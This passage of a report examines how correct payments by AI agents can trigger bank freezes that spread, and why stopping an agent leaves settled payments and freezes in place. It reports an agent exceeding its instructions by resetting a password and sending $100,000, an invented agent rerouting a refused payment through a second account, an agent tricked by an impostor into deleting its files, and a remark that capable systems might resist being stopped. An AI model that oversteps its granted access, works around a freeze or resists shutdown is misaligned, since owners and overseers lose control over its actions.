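Member states must also bring a companion directive into national law by 10 July 2027. It lets financial intelligence units suspend a transaction for up to ten working days and the use of an account for up to five, with longer periods possible in some countries. The bank's own duty to refrain applies to the suspicious transaction and does not automatically cover other payments from the account, but an account suspension stops those too, including any the agent makes.

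### The United States

US banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, but they do not ask the authorities for consent to process them. The report is generally due within 30 calendar days of the bank detecting the facts, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Filing a report does not stop the payment or oblige the bank to freeze the account, and the bank may keep serving the customer.

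When a US bank freezes an account on suspicion, it usually relies on the account contract, unless a court or another authority has ordered the freeze. The reporting rules set no deadline for ending such a freeze. A UK customer who knew about a consent request could count the days until the deadline, but a US customer in the same position often has only the contract's wording to go on.

Sanctions rules are stricter. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone subject to US jurisdiction must block property in which a sanctioned party has an interest and report it to the Treasury's sanctions office. A block can keep the money out of reach for years. If US law forbids a payment but no sanctioned party has an interest in the money, the bank rejects the payment instead, and the money stays with the payer.

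The Treasury can impose civil penalties for a sanctions breach even if the payer neither knew nor intended anything wrong, so a correct payment can still violate sanctions. Enzer and colleagues imagine a US company whose agent follows a routine instruction and sends stablecoins to a wallet linked to Iran's central bank. In a real case, Tether, which issues stablecoins, worked with US law enforcement to freeze about $344 million in tokens tied to that bank. An issuer with this control can freeze the tokens in a wallet without involving a bank, so an agent that pays in stablecoins can also face a freeze.

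Customers can sometimes get a licence to use blocked money. In 2024–25 the UK's sanctions office made 904 decisions on individual licences, according to HSF Kramer's *Effective sanctions*. It granted 471 and refused 35, while applicants withdrew another 361. A licence is of little use to a company whose name merely resembles a listed one, because it needs the bank to recognise the false match.

### Why the bank may not give the reason

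A bank that files a report generally cannot tell the customer about it. Revealing a report or an investigation when this could harm the investigation is called tipping off. In the UK, it can lead to up to two years in prison. EU law has a similar ban. In the United States, banks and their staff may not disclose a report or any information that would reveal its existence.

The secrecy covers the report and the investigation. It does not usually prevent the bank from telling customers that it has restricted their account, or from asking for invoices. But if a bank explained every restriction except those connected with a report, customers could infer from the missing explanation that a report existed. A bank can avoid this by giving everyone the same vague message, but then many customers are not told why their accounts were restricted, even when no report exists.

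An agent acts for the customer, so telling the agent something in effect tells the customer. Better agent software or a more detailed message format would not help, because the bank would still have to leave the reason out. The UK's fraud delay is different because the bank must tell the payer about it. An owner is therefore likely to get an explanation if the bank regards them as a possible victim, but may hear only that a review is under way if it regards them as a possible launderer.

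Data protection law gives limited help. Freshfields notes that people in the UK generally have a right to know when software makes certain decisions about them without meaningful human review, and to ask for one. These rights belong to individuals, so a manufacturing company could not use them.

The law also protects banks that report in good faith. In the UK, such a report creates no civil liability. EU law gives the same protection even if the bank did not know exactly which crime it suspected and no crime had taken place. US law protects a bank from liability for reporting and for not telling the customer.

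These rules protect the report, but a customer's losses usually come from the account restriction. In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, customers claimed more than $300 million in damages after the bank delayed four transfers in 2006 and 2007 because it suspected money laundering. The High Court rejected the claim in 2012 because it accepted that the bank's staff had genuinely held the suspicion. The ruling did not depend on the customers being guilty, so a manufacturer whose payments were entirely correct could lose a similar case if an analyst had honestly suspected the payments.

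### What the official counts show

The UK National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* record 866,616 suspicious activity reports and 57,666 consent requests for the year to March 2025, or about one request for every 15 reports. For banks with a full licence that used the agency's new reporting system, it was about one for every 19. Most reports are filed without a request for permission to do anything, and the customers concerned may never notice them.

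The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* gives 2,881 refusals for the year to March 2024, about 5 percent of that year's 57,081 requests. Neopay's *UKFIU Annual Report shows Denied DAML Requests up 59%* claims that refusals rose again the following year, but gives no number. Neopay sells compliance training, and the 59 percent in its headline is the growth in the amount of money denied, not the number of refusals.

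That amount reached a record £382.6 million in 2024–25, through 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). A single request accounted for more than £103 million, over a quarter of the total, so the total is a poor guide to the typical case. Decisions on requests took 2.8 days on average, down from 3.11, according to AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026). Investigators used 151 court-approved extensions of the moratorium, equal to about 0.3 percent of the number of requests, so freezes that last the full seven months must be rare, at least by this route.

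Two other figures come closer to showing how many customers' accounts were wrongly frozen. In 2023–24, 906 of the refused requests, or 31 percent, later received consent, compared with 72 the year before. The National Crime Agency attributes the rise mainly to investigators using the first moratorium to look further into cases. The agency refused 1,804 requests in cases where it knew of no earlier investigation. Of these, 976 led to the authorities denying someone money, while the other 828, or 46 percent, did not.

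Neither group was necessarily innocent. Investigators may have lacked time or evidence, and some of these cases led to other action that the agency doesn't yet record. However, getting consent doesn't make up for a lawful customer's month-long wait. The figures make it likely that the authorities held up some lawful money, but they aren't enough to estimate how much.

The larger gap is that these are counts of requests rather than frozen accounts, and one customer can be the subject of several requests. A bank can also freeze an account under its contract, find the missing invoice and lift the freeze without contacting the authorities. None of these figures include such freezes, which may well be the most common kind for a correct payment.

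Complaint statistics do not supply the missing data. The regular UK figures are organised mainly by product, such as current accounts, so they give no clean count of complaints about freezes. Even a good count would mix complaints from lawful customers with complaints from criminals, and would leave out people who gave up.

US figures are even less informative. The Treasury's financial intelligence unit received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The US has no consent requests to count, and the number of reports does not indicate how many accounts banks froze.

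### Documented cases

There appears to be no published case of a bank freezing an account after an AI agent made a correct payment. One of the closest reports, relayed in Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), describes an agent that reset a customer's login password, changed which accounts could be used for transfers, and then sent $100,000 without the customer's full approval. If the report is accurate, the payment was not correct, because the agent exceeded its instructions.

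The lack of cases is weak evidence that such freezes don't happen. Jones Walker also notes that many agents are hard for banks to detect, because they run in browsers without identifying information and may imitate human typing and clicking. A bank could freeze an account after an agent's payment without knowing that an agent was involved. The account's owner would know about the agent but might not know which payment raised suspicion. Someone would need to know both facts to document a case.

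Ordinary automated payments provide a better-documented example. During the pandemic, Bank of America distributed unemployment benefits for several US states through prepaid cards. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that the bank had replaced proper fraud investigations with an automated filter that could freeze an account based on a simple set of warning signs. People who had done nothing wrong then struggled to get their money back. The bureau and a second regulator fined the bank $225 million.

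The case shows that software at a large bank has frozen the money of many lawful customers, that reversing the freezes took far longer than imposing them, and that US regulators may act against a bank for how it freezes accounts. It cannot show how often monitoring for money laundering would freeze an agent's account, because the bank was looking for fraud in a benefits programme under exceptional pressure.

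### The freeze at 16:20

Fifteen minutes is plenty of time for software to freeze the manufacturer's account, and perhaps enough for an analyst to do so after a quick look, but hardly enough for an investigation and a report. The bank therefore most likely froze the account at 16:20 under the account contract. It can no longer hold the five payments because they have already settled.

Suppose a bank officer reports the manufacturer on Friday evening. The table shows how the time limits would run if there were no public holidays.

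| Regime | If the authorities do not respond | If they intervene |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The bank has consent once the Tuesday of the second week has passed, 11 days after the report | A refusal on that Tuesday could block the money until day 41, or day 227 with every extension |
| EU, from 10 July 2027 | The bank may carry out the reported transaction from Thursday | The financial intelligence unit can usually suspend the account for up to five working days |
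| US | No time limit applies, and the contract continues to govern the freeze | A court order or a sanctions block sets its own terms |

None of these limits expires before the payroll falls due at 09:00 on Monday. In the UK, even a reply in the average time of 2.8 days would come too late. The bank could still lift its own freeze over the weekend if an analyst was on duty and was no longer suspicious.

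The payment data are consistent with either a dishonest supplier or a dishonest manufacturer, and which money is frozen depends largely on whom the bank suspects. If it suspects only the supplier, it has little reason to treat the remaining €262,000 as criminal money, and the supplier's bank has the stronger case for freezing the €48,000 that has arrived. If it suspects the manufacturer of splitting up criminal money of its own, the whole balance comes under suspicion.

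Five delivery notes would probably settle the matter, and they are most useful early on. An analyst who received them on Friday evening could close the case and release the account. Once the bank had filed a report and been refused consent, it would take a considerable legal risk by paying out based on the same documents, and would probably wait for the authorities.

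## How one freeze spreads to other accounts and firms

After the bank freezes the manufacturer's account at 16:20, the €262,000 is still there, but the manufacturer cannot use it. People and firms expecting money from the account do not receive it, and banks may also begin to suspect other accounts because they are connected to this one. A payee with savings can absorb a missed payment, but savings do not prevent a freeze on the payee's own account, because a bank can freeze a large balance as easily as a small one.

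### Payments that depended on the account

The manufacturer's payroll of €120,000 is due at 09:00 on Monday. The balance would cover it twice, but the payment fails because money cannot leave the account. The 40 employees go without an average of €3,000 each. Some can wait a week, but others may miss a rent or loan payment and pass part of the shortfall on to a landlord or lender. The manufacturer's own payments for loans, taxes and electricity can fail in the same way.

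If the freeze stops only outgoing payments, customers can continue to pay into the account, but the manufacturer can't use the money for wages. The manufacturer could ask customers to pay into a different account, but many will hesitate because a sudden change of bank details is a common sign of invoice fraud.

*Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. Horn says Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 locked inside, almost ruining his business. Eighteen months later he was suing to get the money back. This is only Horn's side of a lawsuit, and no AI agent was involved. If his version is accurate, a freeze can nearly destroy a firm without spreading to any other account.

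### Linked accounts and payees

A bank that suspects one account has reason to look at others connected to it, such as the company's savings account, the directors' personal accounts, or accounts that share a phone number. The right-to-work case described by the UK's National Crime Agency began with one flagged account and ended with the forfeiture of money from several.

The supplier may also come under review. If it uses the same bank as the manufacturer, an analyst can open its account history at once. If it uses another bank, that bank's software may flag five equal payments arriving within minutes from a company that has never paid the supplier before, even if the bank doesn't know about the manufacturer's freeze. If the supplier's account is also frozen, the second freeze would look like a result of the first, although the same five payments caused both.

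A freeze on the supplier's account could involve many more parties. If the supplier has 200 customers, analysts may want to examine payments from all of them. The supplier also can't pay its own bills from the frozen account. Some monitoring models that researchers have tested use links between accounts, so suspicion of one account could raise the suspicion scores of linked accounts before any analyst looks at them.

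### Shared fraud records

Many UK banks share records of suspected fraud through a membership body called Cifas. A record can last up to six years, and another bank that finds it may refuse to open an account or may close an existing one. Before adding someone, members are supposed to have evidence strong enough to report to the police. Five equal payments to a new supplier fall well short of that standard, and the manufacturer's bank suspects money laundering rather than fraud.

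A correct payment is therefore unlikely to put its owner in such a database, but a mistaken entry could cause trouble for years after the bank lifted the freeze. Banks have less freedom to share suspicions of money laundering because their reports to the authorities are confidential. Some countries do allow banks to share these suspicions under certain conditions. Nobody seems to have published a count of lawful customers who lost an account at one bank because of another bank's suspicion.

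### Marked wallets and frozen tokens

Agents that pay in digital currency can deal with many parties in a single task. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes an agent that buys market data from a second agent, asks a third to analyse a transaction, and pays another service to execute it. Anyone can see such payments on a public blockchain. Specialist firms trace them and mark wallets linked to crime or sanctions, and exchanges use the marks to decide whose money to accept. Banks normally keep their flags private, but every service that buys the tracing data can see that a wallet is marked and may refuse its money.

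An agent with an honest owner can also acquire such a link. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* warns that an agent told to find the best return or the most efficient route may use high-risk venues or deal indirectly with sanctioned wallets. TRM Labs sells tracing software and gives no actual case.

The number of affected wallets depends on how far the marking extends. If every wallet pays five new ones, a rule that marks everything within three steps of a sanctioned wallet covers 155 others, though the sanctioned wallet paid only five of them directly. A usable rule has to give less weight to small or distant links, and choosing the weights takes judgement.

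A crypto wallet's owner usually cannot refuse an incoming payment. In August 2022 the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes coins to hide their origin. Someone then sent small amounts from it to the wallets of well-known people, and the website of Aave, a lending service, blocked some of the recipients.

A stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the tokens in a wallet, as Tether did with those tied to Iran's central bank. The token's code enforces the freeze, so it applies wherever the owner tries to spend them. Tokens that the wallet paid out earlier remain usable unless the issuer freezes those too. If the wallet belongs to an agent, every service it was due to pay goes unpaid, just as the manufacturer's staff do. TRM Labs recommends that people deliberately review decisions to freeze assets, even where software handles the detection.

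### What the agent does after a refusal

When an account is frozen, the agent often receives only a refusal with a vague code. It still has an invoice to pay, so it may try again, wait, ask the owner, or look for another way to pay. Some developers and vendors promote the ability to switch payment methods as a benefit. Davidovic and Tourpe describe agents that could choose the most efficient payment path across banks, local partners and digital tokens, and adjust when conditions change.

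In a variant of the invented example, the owner doesn't stop the agent at 16:30, and the agent also has access to a second company account. When the bank refuses the sixth payment at 18:00, the agent treats the refusal as an ordinary technical failure and sends the payment from the second account a few seconds later. The bank sees a customer under review moving money through another account less than two hours after the freeze. This looks like an attempt to get around the freeze, so the bank has a reason to restrict the second account as well.

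The rerouted payment is still correct if the owner's instructions cover both accounts, even though it makes the owner look worse. If they cover only the first account, the agent has exceeded its instructions.

A human bookkeeper could make the same mistake, but would probably call the bank before trying a second account. How often payment agents reroute after a refusal is unknown, and must depend heavily on how their developers set them up. An agent that stops at the first refusal and tells its owner does not add to the spread.

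### A simple model of the spread

Suppose each restriction directly causes *m* further restrictions on average. The first freeze causes *m* others, those cause *m*² between them, and so on. The expected total, including the first freeze, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m),

as long as *m* is below 1.

| Further restrictions caused by each one (*m*) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
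| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No finite limit |

The total grows slowly at first and then very fast. An increase from 0.1 to 0.2 barely changes it, while an increase from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. At exactly 1, almost any cascade still stops by chance eventually, but rare, extremely long ones make the average total infinite. Above 1, the cascade in the model may never stop.

The model counts restrictions, so the missed payroll does not enter it unless it leads to another restricted account. It also rests on several assumptions:

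- Every restriction has the same average effect, whether it hits a student's account or a wholesaler's.
- Restrictions cause others independently of one another.
- There are always more accounts to restrict. In reality, the manufacturer, its directors and its supplier are all connected, so later reviews will often lead back to accounts that are already frozen.
- Nothing happens to *m* over time, and no bank lifts a freeze before it can cause another.

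The spread can be hard to detect when some accounts cause many more further restrictions than others. Suppose nine restrictions in ten cause no others, while the tenth hits a busy supplier and causes five. Each restriction then causes an average of 0.5 others (*m* = 0.5), and the expected total is 2, including the first. Yet 90 percent of cascades end with the first account, so someone who studied only a few cases would probably conclude that freezes do not spread.

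The agent's reaction can change *m* considerably. Suppose linked accounts, payees and shared records together contribute 0.2, which gives an expected total of 1.25. Now suppose the agent also tries a second account after half of all refusals, and the bank restricts that account in four out of five of those cases. This adds 0.4, so *m* rises to 0.6 and the expected total doubles to 2.5. These figures are invented, and there is no published estimate of *m* for payments by agents or by people.

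A bank could partly estimate how much freezes spread by counting, in its own files, the accounts that its analysts reviewed and restricted because of an earlier restriction. Counting freezes that happen close together would not be enough, since one payment pattern can cause many freezes independently.

### Ten thousand agents with the same habit

Suppose 10,000 agents each make one lawful payment, and each payment has a 0.5 percent chance of being flagged. If the flags are independent, 50 payments will be flagged on average, and the number will almost always be between about 30 and 70.

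If the agents share a model, or software with the same default settings, they may all pay in the same way, for example by sending a separate transfer for every invoice at 16:00 on Fridays. If that pattern matches a monitoring rule, the rule could flag all 10,000 payments. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that it flags them all, and that otherwise it flags none. The expected number of flags is still 50, but the bank gets either none or 10,000. Analysts who can clear 200 flags a day would need a quarter of a day for 50 flags and 50 working days for 10,000.

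Even weak dependence makes a large difference. For *n* payments, each with a chance *f* of a flag and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the number of flags is

√( n f (1 − f) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ).

For the 10,000 payments, this is about 7 if ρ is zero and about 71 if ρ is 1 percent. Adding customers does not average the problem away if they all use the same agent.

No flag here causes another, so this is not a cascade, but it gives a cascade many more places to start. This many flags would also require banks to use similar rules. If the agents' owners are spread evenly over 20 banks and only three have the rule, the bad case produces 1,500 flags instead of 10,000.

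Davidovic and Tourpe describe a different risk from similar agents but do not estimate its size. If many agents pay at the same moment or by the same route, their payments can strain banks' liquidity, delay settlement and fail, even if monitoring flags none of them.

### The theory of shared models as a systemic risk

The most developed theory of this spread comes from two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They consider a "fleet" of agents that all rely on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model, for their reasoning. They argue that sharing a model sets a minimum on the fleet's expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases), however many agents join. Their mathematics also includes a threshold for contagion between agents. Splitting the fleet into segments can affect contagion but does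 not lower the minimum expected shortfall.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor, and that reducing it requires limiting dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. The paper is preliminary, gives only their own views and uses illustrative numbers throughout. They describe fitting the theory to real data as the central open problem.

The argument about shared exposure applies well to the 10,000 agents, but other parts of the theory fit correct payments poorly. Its basic quantity is the chance that an agent takes a harmful action, multiplied by the severity and reach of the harm. A correct payment is not a harmful action in that sense, because most of the harm comes from the bank's response. The contagion model links agents that depend on one another, but the manufacturer's agent and a neighbouring firm's agent may be connected only through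 their bank.

The paper's strongest claims also depend heavily on its assumptions about irreversible harm. One axiom holds that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, which almost directly implies that detection is no substitute for prevention. Another assumption implies that monitoring during operation does not change the chance of an irreversible systemic event. These assumptions fit an instant transfer that has already settled, because review cannot return the money. They fit a freeze much less well, because a bank can lift it after receiving the five delivery notes. The harm from a freeze becomes irreversible only if the freeze lasts long enough, for example to bankrupt the manufacturer.

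The theory also suggests that banks could reduce customers' shared exposure to false flags by using different rules, even if the customers' agents were identical. The exposure arises when agents have the same payment habit and banks have the same rule that reacts to it. Customers who use different models could therefore still be exposed if their agents had the same habit.

### When a large bank cannot pay

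Data on payments between banks give a better idea of how the effects of missing money spread. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, studied a bank that can receive payments but cannot send them, much like a frozen account. They used 2018 records from Fedwire, the US system for large payments, which then carried about $2.8 trillion a day.

One study took each day's payments between banks and deleted those sent by one of the five most active banks, leaving the rest unchanged. It then recalculated how much money every other bank would have held at the end of the day. It counted a bank as impaired if its balance fell more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

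Excluding the attacked bank, an average of 6 percent of institutions were impaired, but they held 38 percent of bank assets. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the figure at 31 percent of the network in the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. When all the clients of one major service provider failed together, the impaired banks held an average of 60 percent of assets.

In a further scenario, other banks reacted by holding back their own payments. This impaired few additional banks and made the measured impact only about 1 percent larger, although the withheld payments came close to the value of a day's US economic output. Longer failures were far worse, with the other banks' combined shortfall rising from about $122 billion after one day to about $1 trillion after five. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, also estimated that an attack in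 the turbulent weeks of late February and early March 2020 would have had about 50 percent more impact than one in the rest of that year.

The study shows that the spread depends heavily on the position of the party that cannot pay. It does not show that a freeze on a manufacturer would have similar effects, because the five banks together sent about half of all payments by value. The study uses a statistical threshold for impairment, so an impaired bank may not have failed to pay anyone. The simulation does not include suspicion, so it gives no value for *m*.

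*The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) tests part of this reasoning with evidence from a later cyberattack that forced a technology provider for banks offline for several days. Banks that used the provider had difficulty sending payments, although contingency plans cut the effect by more than half. Other banks then received less money than they expected.

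*Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found that those other banks still made their own payments. Banks with enough reserves used them, smaller banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve, and larger ones borrowed in the market. Kotidis and Schreft credit these adjustments with stopping the spread. The manufacturer's employees can't borrow from a central bank, so the finding applies to them only if they have savings or credit.

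### Synapse

The collapse of Synapse in 2024 froze the money of many people who were not suspected of laundering it. Synapse was a US company that connected about 100 financial apps to four banks. The apps' customers often had no direct relationship with the bank that held their money, and Synapse kept the records of who owned what.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. By 13 May one of its banks, Evolve, had told the court that it had lost access to Synapse's computer systems and had to freeze customers' accounts. The court-appointed trustee, McWilliams (2024), explained in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* that the money was hard to release because a customer's deposits might go to one bank while the withdrawals came from another, so no single bank could work out what it owed. Synapse dismissed its last employees on 24 May for lack of funds, and Evolve said it needed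 people who knew the system to interpret the records.

The freeze spread beyond the company to more than 100,000 customers who could not reach their savings, NBC Los Angeles reported. According to Banking Dive, about 85,000 of them were with one app, Yotta, and another app, Copper, abruptly ended its bank accounts and debit cards. The banks appeared to hold about $180 million, but customers were owed $265 million.

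Later counts changed the first figure. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reports that the banks held about $219 million in May 2024 and had since paid out most of it, but a gap of $65 million to $95 million remained. Some of the money was apparently missing before the bankruptcy. CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*, an enforcement notice from the US consumer finance regulator, puts the gap at $60 million to $90 million and says that customers had no access to their funds for weeks or months. According to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*, the regulator has since set aside $46,248,291 for the victims, about half to three-quarters of its estimate of the gap.

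National Law Review's *When Your Bank Fails* (2026) identifies the root cause as Synapse's inability to match customers reliably to their shares of pooled accounts, in which a bank holds many people's money together. A company that offers payment agents could create the same dependence if it paid from a pooled account, because one freeze on that account would stop payments for every customer, even those whose own payments nobody had questioned.

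Synapse involved neither agents nor flagged payments, so it isn't evidence of how often agents' payments lead to freezes. It also doesn't fit the branching model well, since one failure hit thousands of accounts directly instead of passing from one to the next. Part of the Synapse customers' money also seems to have been missing, whereas the manufacturer's €262,000 is all there.

### Why most cascades probably stay small

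Suspicion does not spread easily from one bank to another, because each sets its own rules and thresholds. Payments that look suspicious to the manufacturer's bank may look ordinary to the supplier's. Caps on an agent's spending also limit how much money can reach a suspect payee and how much a payee loses if a payment fails.

Human review probably matters most. The Bank Policy Institute's survey found about one report to the authorities for every 25 alerts. Suppose a freeze leads analysts to examine ten linked accounts, and they restrict one in 25 of them. Then *m* is 0.4 and the expected total is about 1.7. If software restricted all ten accounts without review, *m* would be 10. The comparison is rough, because a report is not a freeze, and accounts linked to a suspect may look more suspicious than those behind the average alert. But review can greatly reduce the spread even if analysts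 wrongly restrict several times as many accounts as in this example.

But these protections can weaken together. If a common habit produced 10,000 flags in one afternoon, the analysts would fall weeks behind, and the bank might let software decide in the meantime, as Bank of America did with unemployment benefits during the pandemic. *m* could then rise just when the number of initial freezes was highest. Differences between banks would also protect less if many banks bought the same monitoring software.

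For a single correct payment on an ordinary Friday, *m* is more likely to be close to zero than to one. The manufacturer's bank may review the directors' accounts, find nothing and leave them alone. Only one account is then frozen, but 40 people still don't get their wages on Monday.

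## Why stopping the agent does not stop the effects

A stop control is any means by which a person or a system halts an agent's further actions. It does not affect actions the agent has already completed, or how banks respond to them. In the invented example, the owner tells the agent to stop at 16:30, ten minutes after the bank froze the account. Even if the agent stops at once, the account stays frozen, the supplier keeps the €48,000 and the payroll still fails on Monday.

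### What a stop control acts on

A payment agent combines a language model with ordinary software. The model produces a request, such as an instruction to pay €9,600 to a certain account, and the software sends it to the bank. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, concludes from this division that conventional measures can halt an agent whatever its model produces. The owner of a payment agent can act on three things:

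- The process is the running software. Ending it prevents new decisions, but another program may start it again.
- The credentials are the password, token or permission that the bank accepts. After the owner revokes them, the bank should refuse new instructions from the agent, but instructions it accepted earlier can still go ahead.
- The queue holds payments that the agent has prepared but not yet sent. Deleting an entry cancels that payment.

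Stopping only one of these can leave the others working. If the owner ends the process but a separate scheduling program holds the sixth payment, that program may still send it at 18:00 with a valid token. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a stored credential can keep giving access long after the user meant it to lapse.

Several companies may also control different parts of one agent. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's software, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. No single halt stops everything. For example, if the provider stops the model from answering, the agent's software may still carry out requests it has already received.

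The software must also check who is ordering the stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had copied its owner's display name. A stop ordered by an impostor could make a business miss payments even if no bank had flagged anything.

### What the stop changes at 16:30

The table sorts everything in the example by its state when the owner stops the agent.

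| State | What is in it | Who can still change it | Does the stop change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued | The sixth payment, scheduled for 18:00 | The owner, or whoever runs the agent's software | Yes, if the stop covers the queue or the credentials |
| Sent but cancellable | The €120,000 payroll, lodged at the bank for Monday | The owner, through the bank, until the deadline for cancelling | No |
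| Settled | The five payments, €48,000 in total | The supplier, by sending money back | No |
| Flagged | The same five payments, in the bank's monitoring system | The bank's analysts | No |
| Frozen | The account and its €262,000 | The bank, unless an authority or a court has intervened | No |
| Reported | Probably nothing yet | The bank decides whether to report; after that, the authorities decide how to respond | No |

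Stopping the agent prevents only the queued payment, which the bank would have refused at 18:00 anyway because the account is frozen. Even if the owner had stopped the agent at 16:01, the result would have been the same, because the five payments left at 16:00 and reached the supplier within seconds.

The owner can still cancel the payroll without involving the agent. Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a payer can normally withdraw a future-dated order until the end of the business day before the agreed date, so the deadline for Monday's payroll is the end of Friday. Business customers can agree different terms with their bank. Cancelling would prevent a failed payment on Monday, but the staff would still need to be paid another way.

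### Settlement finality and recalls

Settlement finality is the point after which the payer can no longer revoke a payment. The Payment Services Directive generally prevents a payer from revoking an immediate order once the payer's bank has received it. In designated payment systems, the Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 also ensures that no one, including a participating bank, can revoke an order after a moment set by the system's rules. The order then stands even if one of the banks later becomes insolvent.

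These rules protect the people who receive money. The supplier can spend the €48,000 at 16:01, and the companies it pays can rely on that money. If the manufacturer could take it back on Monday, those later payments would be in doubt. But even after the payment is final, the supplier's own bank can freeze the money.

The payer can still ask for the money. Instant euro transfers follow a rulebook from the European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, which offers two procedures:

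- In a recall, the payer's bank asks for the money back because the payment was a duplicate, resulted from a technical error or was fraudulent. Depending on national law and the account contract, the payee's bank may need the payee's consent before it takes the money from the account.
- In a request for recall by the payer, the reason can be a wrong amount, a wrong account number or simply the payer's wish. The payee has to agree.

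Five correct payments meet none of the grounds for the first procedure, so the manufacturer would have to use the second, which requires the supplier's consent. A supplier that has delivered the goods has little reason to give it. The supplier's bank also has up to 15 banking business days to answer, and the money may be gone by then. The US instant payment systems, FedNow and RTP, also let a bank request a return, but the other bank can refuse.

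Software can send such a request in a second, but neither a better agent nor a faster stop control can supply the supplier's consent.

### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Financial regulators dealt with fast automated systems long before AI agents began to pay bills. Since 2018, an EU regulation on algorithmic trading (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) has required investment firms to have a "kill functionality". In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from its human traders and clients, on every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

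The kill function does not reverse completed trades. If an algorithm has bought 10,000 shares and has orders open for another 40,000, the function cancels those orders, but the firm still owns the 10,000 shares and must pay for them.

Applied to payments, the same rule would cancel the sixth payment and perhaps the payroll, but not the five supplier payments. It would achieve less than it does in trading for two reasons. An order to buy shares can wait in the market for hours, whereas an instant payment is open for only a few seconds. The trading firm can also sell its unwanted 10,000 shares to anyone at the market price, but the manufacturer can get its €48,000 back only from the supplier.

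EU law lets trading venues cancel completed trades in exceptional cases. But the venue decides whether to cancel a trade, just as the bank decides whether to lift a freeze.

### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the person overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (Article 14(4)(e)). The company using the system must assign someone to oversee it. Under Article 26(5), that company must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

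The Act does not define a safe state. Perez also notes that the Act leaves open who may order a halt, on what evidence, and when the system may restart. For a payment agent, a safe state might sensibly mean that no instruction is half-sent, the queue is empty and the company's books match the bank's records. The manufacturer's agent could meet all three conditions at 16:30 while the account remained frozen, because this definition covers the state of the agent, not the account.

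Most payment agents don't have to meet the requirement. The Act has no legal category for agents and classifies AI systems mainly by their use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders, routes them for approval and triggers payment, and classes it as high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness. The Act's entry on this covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so checking a supplier company's finances would not count. If the manufacturer's agent also decided which private customers could pay in instalments, it would probably be high-risk.

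The same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so it does not extend the stop requirement to a bank's fraud scoring software, even though that software may freeze an account.

The duty does not yet apply to high-risk systems. It was due to apply from August 2026, and postponement was still only a proposal when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

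### Who may stop what

Perez, a law professor, argues that the idea of a kill switch is misleading because it makes stopping an agent look like an engineering problem. A switch is useful only if institutions have settled what someone can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

Stopping a technology becomes more complicated as the technology does. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, and doing so is usually safe. A chemical plant needs trained operators to shut it down in a fixed order, because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a leak. Stopping one train affects the others on the line, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate. Several companies each control part of an AI agent, and a capable system might also resist being stopped.

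To test the argument, Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and analyzed 1,213 of them. In about 80 percent of those, nothing stopped the system. Perez judged that in 632 cases a stop was possible but didn't happen, and that in 506 of these the legal authority to act was missing. A survey of forty laws, standards and company policies found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything, three of which concerned an AI system in operation.

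The incident figures are rough. The database collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses harms that someone quietly prevented. The split between legal and technical causes depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. The analysis covered whether anything stopped a system, not whether stopping it repaired the harm.

For correct payments, the most useful part of the argument is Perez's "blind spot of stop", which covers effects an agent has already produced outside its own software, such as messages sent, records changed and payments placed. Halting the agent at any of the six places would not undo these effects.

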